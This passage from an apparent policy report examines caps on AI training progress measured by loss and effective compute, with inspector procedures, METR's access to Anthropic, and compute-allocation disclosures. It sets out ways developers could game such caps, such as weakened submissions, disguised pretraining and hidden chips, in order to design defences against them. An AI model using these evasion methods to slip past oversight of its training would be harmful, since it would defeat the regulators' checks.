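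Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would be good as it stands, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They say it would gain time, and that the backlog does no harm if the limit lasts or if the companies lift it gradually. The backlog would also be smaller than under a limit on overall capability, because post-training can continue to improve. They accept that this makes the limit incomplete. But they argue that a real standard on pretraining would make it easier to restrict post-training later, and that this benefit most likely outweighs the risk of distracting people from better rules.

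They would be much more in favour if the rule also restricted research on algorithms. One way is to limit the compute used for it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have companies report how they divide their compute between serving customers, research that increases capabilities, and other uses. In their illustration, the share for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%. This share covers both experiments on algorithms and the training of stronger models, so both would slow down.

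Barnett's results give reason to doubt that research would slow in proportion, since many important experiments needed little compute. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has a backlog of its own, because a company could move its chips back to research when the rule ended.

### Objections that also apply to effective compute

A cap on effective compute has most of these problems too if developers calculate effective compute from loss. It fails to count the same gains from reinforcement learning and gives companies the same reason to pursue those gains. Every trick that raises the new model's loss also makes its step look smaller.

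The reference ladder also gives developers another way to game the measure. If a developer trained the smallest models in the ladder carelessly, their losses would be too high and the curve would look too steep. With an exponent of 0.17 instead of 0.15, a tenfold step would be measured as 7.6-fold. A regulator could prevent this by training the ladder models itself with a public recipe, but a limit on loss would not need the ladder.

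The unknown floor is also a bigger problem for effective compute, because it affects every step the developer calculates, whereas under a limit on loss it matters only when the regulator sets the limit. But effective compute makes it easier to apply one rule to several companies, since each can measure its step as a ratio.

Matching models on benchmarks instead of loss would capture the gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses, and so remove the incentive to shift effort there. It would not stop a company from submitting a deliberately weakened model or address unused algorithms.

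The more growth a rule permits, the fewer unused improvements pile up. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. If a fixed limit on loss held everyone in place for six months, a company that broke it could jump threefold, which is less than a single step under a cap of 4. After three years, it could jump 729-fold. If a cap instead let effective compute grow fourfold a year, the possible jump after three years would be about 11-fold. Better algorithms would use up only a factor of 3 of the 4 allowed each year, so the company could adopt all of them as it found them, and most of what it held back would be chips.

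## Checking compliance with a cap

An inspector would do most of the work before the main training run starts. Once the regulator and the developer agree on how to convert a loss into a step in effective compute, checking the run mostly means tracking its loss. No regulator has tried this, though developers already make many of the necessary measurements for their own planning.

### Before the run

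The developer names a baseline model, and the inspector confirms that the developer has tested it and used it for long enough. The inspector then chooses the test text and measures the loss of the baseline and its ladder of smaller models on it. Those losses give the reference curve, which converts the cap into a loss limit. In the worked example, a cap of 4 becomes a loss limit of 1.944, or 1.952 with the guard band.

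The developer also submits a forecast, which it makes by training small models with the new recipe, perhaps at $10^{22}$, $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, and extrapolating to the planned run of $3 \times 10^{25}$. The small runs together use about 4% as much compute as the planned run. Here the forecast is 1.912, so the developer must either shrink the run or agree to stop it early.

To check the forecast, the inspector could pick one of the small runs and repeat it. A run of $10^{23}$ FLOP takes about 70,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or three days on a thousand chips. The inspector would also have to compare the code for the small runs with the code for the main run, because a developer could forecast with one recipe and train with another.

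The forecast is useful even if the developer has promised to stop at a loss of 1.952. If the loss falls faster than forecast, the recipe or the data may have changed. If it falls more slowly, the developer may be raising the measured loss on purpose. This wouldn't show up if the developer had also raised the loss in the small runs.

### Stopping at a permitted loss

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and the inspector can measure the loss of each one. Suppose half the reducible loss at the planned end of the run would come from too few parameters and half from too little text. With both exponents at 0.30, the model would reach a loss of 1.952 about a third of the way through, which is day 31 of a 90-day run. The loss would then be falling by a little over 0.001 a day, so with daily tests the step would overshoot the cap by about 4% at most.

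A developer that stops training early would have used only about 9% more FLOP than if it had planned a smaller model to reach the same loss. But the model would have nearly 80% more parameters than it needed and would cost correspondingly more to run, which gives developers a commercial reason to forecast accurately.

A checkpoint usually looks weaker than the model it could soon become. Towards the end of a run, developers make smaller adjustments to the parameters, which usually lowers the loss further. A developer that stopped at a loss of 1.952 and then finished the model this way could end up over the cap. The inspector should therefore have the developer finish a copy of the checkpoint and measure that copy. Doing this every day would be expensive, but it is only necessary when the loss is getting close to the limit.

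A cap based on benchmark scores is harder to keep, because the developer gets the final score only once the model exists, when somebody could already be using or stealing it. With a stopping point based on loss, a bad forecast costs the developer money but doesn't have to cause a violation. A developer that honestly forecast a step of 7.5 under a cap of 8, but would have reached 10, would stop at 8. It also wouldn't matter much whether the run was lucky.

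*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) is an early proposal of this kind. It suggests that a developer with better algorithms or data start with much less compute than the frontier model used, then pause to see how much the loss and the real capabilities have improved. Hillebrandt's reason is that people can count compute precisely, while the effect of better algorithms varies more. The intervals between tests would shrink exponentially after perhaps $10^{22}$ FLOP. Training would stop automatically if capability jumped, or at $10^{26}$ FLOP if it did not.

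Hillebrandt's example of a first pause, at $10^{19}$ FLOP, is probably too early to reveal much. That is a millionth of the old model's compute in the worked example, and some methods help only at large scale. Hillebrandt also warns that a model can look worse than others early in training and overtake them later. It would be better to time the first pause by how efficient the new recipe might be. If the developer thinks the recipe is between 2 and 5 times as efficient as the old one, a cap of 4 allows at least $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP before the first pause. In the example, the step measured then would be about 2.4, which implies that the recipe is about 3 times as efficient, so training could continue.

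### After the run

When the run ends, the inspector should repeat the measurement on text the developer has never seen. Suppose the old model had memorised 1% of the agreed test text. Its loss on that text would be 1.980 instead of 2.000, and a cap of 4 would seem to allow a new loss of 1.927. The step to a model with that loss would really be 6.3. On new text, the old model would lose its advantage and the inspector would measure the larger step.

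Neither model can have trained on text written after both finished training, but such text may favour the more recent model, whose training data covers more recent events and software. A small difference between the two measurements would therefore not prove cheating. Older private documents that were never on the internet would avoid this problem.

If the inspector tests the model with new text on the developer's machines, the developer can copy the text, so the inspector should assume that each set of text works only once. The inspector could instead run the test on hardware that the developer doesn't control, but many developers would probably refuse to move the model there because the weights are so valuable.

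### Access and trade secrets

The inspector needs different access at each stage, and some of it would be very useful to a rival.

| Stage | What the inspector needs | What a leak could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Code, data mix, FLOP and losses for the small runs; use of the baseline model and its ladder | How efficient the new recipe is, and why |
| During | Loss at checkpoints; compute logs for the run | The run's size and progress |
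| After | The new model's token probabilities on new text; logs of later training | How strong an unreleased model is |
| Throughout | Records of all the company's chips and what they are doing | Total capacity and research priorities |

The material on the small runs is probably the most sensitive, because a rival with the code and data mix could copy the improvement without doing the research. Inspectors could reduce this risk by working on the company's machines and taking away only the loss values.

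Outsiders already get some of this access. Between August and October 2026, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they reviewed data on training compute and internal performance data for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they saw internal training metrics and that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, which an inspector would need in order to measure their loss on new text.

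Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts that it could not describe publicly. An outsider checking an effective compute figure would need much the same information.

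Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up, which is a reasonable concern. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly. The company offers evaluators deep access instead. A few months earlier, though, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and apart from exceptions noted in the report, they redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That report covered the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies. Companies may be more willing to let outsiders publish evidence about how models behave than about how efficiently the companies train them, and a cap on effective compute depends mostly on evidence about efficiency.

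A cap could still work if the inspector published only a verdict, because METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions. The public would have to trust the inspector, though, and METR's conclusion involved a lot of judgement. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The team was not unanimous, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An inspector with an agreed text and curve would have much less to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify. An auditor could cleanly verify that a model's loss is above 1.944, but that is a claim about loss rather than risk.

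Anthropic's reporting shows why companies should not judge borderline cases themselves. In August the company told the public that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. The private version of the report stated this less confidently, Brinsa writes, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

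Voluntary access also gives evaluators a reason to avoid criticising companies. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. An inspector enforcing a cap would need a legal right to the evidence and would probably need to be barred from joining a company straight after inspecting it.

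### Incentives under a relative cap

A cap on steps gives a developer a reason to make its old model look stronger, as well as the reason it would have under a fixed limit to make its new model look weaker. It could press for a test text that suits the old model, or train that model a little more and submit the improved version as the baseline. This might not look suspicious, because companies usually want their current model to look good anyway.

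Understating a new model's effective compute also lowers the limit for the next model, because the new model becomes the baseline. Suppose the cap allows each model at most four times the effective compute of the one before, and the first model has an effective compute of 1. The second really has 6, but the developer makes it look like 4. The third may then measure at most 16. If the developer understates it by the same factor of 1.5, its true figure can be at most 24, which is four times the second's. A constant understatement therefore lets the developer exceed the cap only once. To exceed it by the same factor at every step, the developer would have to understate successive models by factors of 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4.

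This protection fails if the developer can have the baseline measured again. The developer could drop the trick, show the second model's true figure of 6, and get permission for a third model that measures 24 but really has 36. The inspector should therefore keep a record of the loss from the earlier inspection. If the same model later scores much better on the same text, the developer should have to explain why.

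The developer could also move its gains to stages that the inspector doesn't measure. It could shift training to reinforcement learning, which worries Kaplan and which a cap based on loss allows. Or it could train the model on ordinary text during fine-tuning and call that post-training. Compute logs would help the inspector detect this disguised pretraining, since they should include a large job running on web text or code after pretraining officially ended.

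### Disclosing how companies divide their compute

A developer could also evade a cap by training the forbidden model on chips the auditor doesn't know about. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that this threatens almost any rule for slowing AI development. An auditor has to verify that the known chips are doing what the company claims and that there are no hidden ones. Lifland therefore wants companies to start by disclosing how they use all their compute and letting outside auditors check.

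Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company would log every job on its chips, with its owner, the chip type, the time, and the code and data. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and use AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs contribute to AI capabilities. It might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 other projects chosen at random in proportion to their compute. An auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would like companies to publish it where false statements carry real liability, such as in their financial reports.

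The disclosures would make it possible to enforce a cap on capabilities research. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting it to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors, by a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers some support for the approach. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

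$$\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

Cutting research compute from 66% of the total to 15% would then roughly halve the rate of progress if labour stayed the same. The real reduction could be larger, because the compute used to run AI researchers would also count towards the cap.

This approach avoids most of the measurements that make effective compute difficult to calculate. It needs no test text, reference curve or efficiency multiplier, and an auditor can count chip-hours without estimating FLOP. The hard part is deciding which work to count. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and admit that there are many edge cases.

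The figures also reveal less than a training recipe would. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. But Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of the split between capabilities and safety halfway through METR's visit, before METR had reached any conclusion. A company may be willing to publish its figures but reluctant to let someone verify them.

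Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would work against a company determined to cheat, but they think additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even in that case. This figure isn't directly comparable with the factor of 1.24 in the error budget for a step of 4, because the two describe different things. If a company had the equivalent of 500,000 H100s and hid 6% of them, those 30,000 chips could perform about $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is close to the upper limit that McCandlish gave for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. An audit with a 6% error might therefore be accurate enough to show that research had slowed overall, but not to rule out a single forbidden run.

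An accurate disclosure also wouldn't show how large a step the company had taken. With 15% of its chips, the same company could perform $2.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 90 days, which is 23 times the old model's raw compute in the worked example, before counting any improvement in algorithms. The cap on research compute would allow that jump as long as the company did little other capabilities research at the same time. The cap would also loosen as the company bought more chips. If its total compute tripled every year, 15% of the new total would exceed 66% of the original total after about 16 months.

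Lifland considers capability measurements necessary for some proposals and highly desirable for all. An inspector enforcing a cap on steps would need a complete account of the company's chips to be sure that the inspected run was the only one. A regulator could use the same logs for both rules, so it could introduce the disclosures first and add loss checks for the largest runs later.
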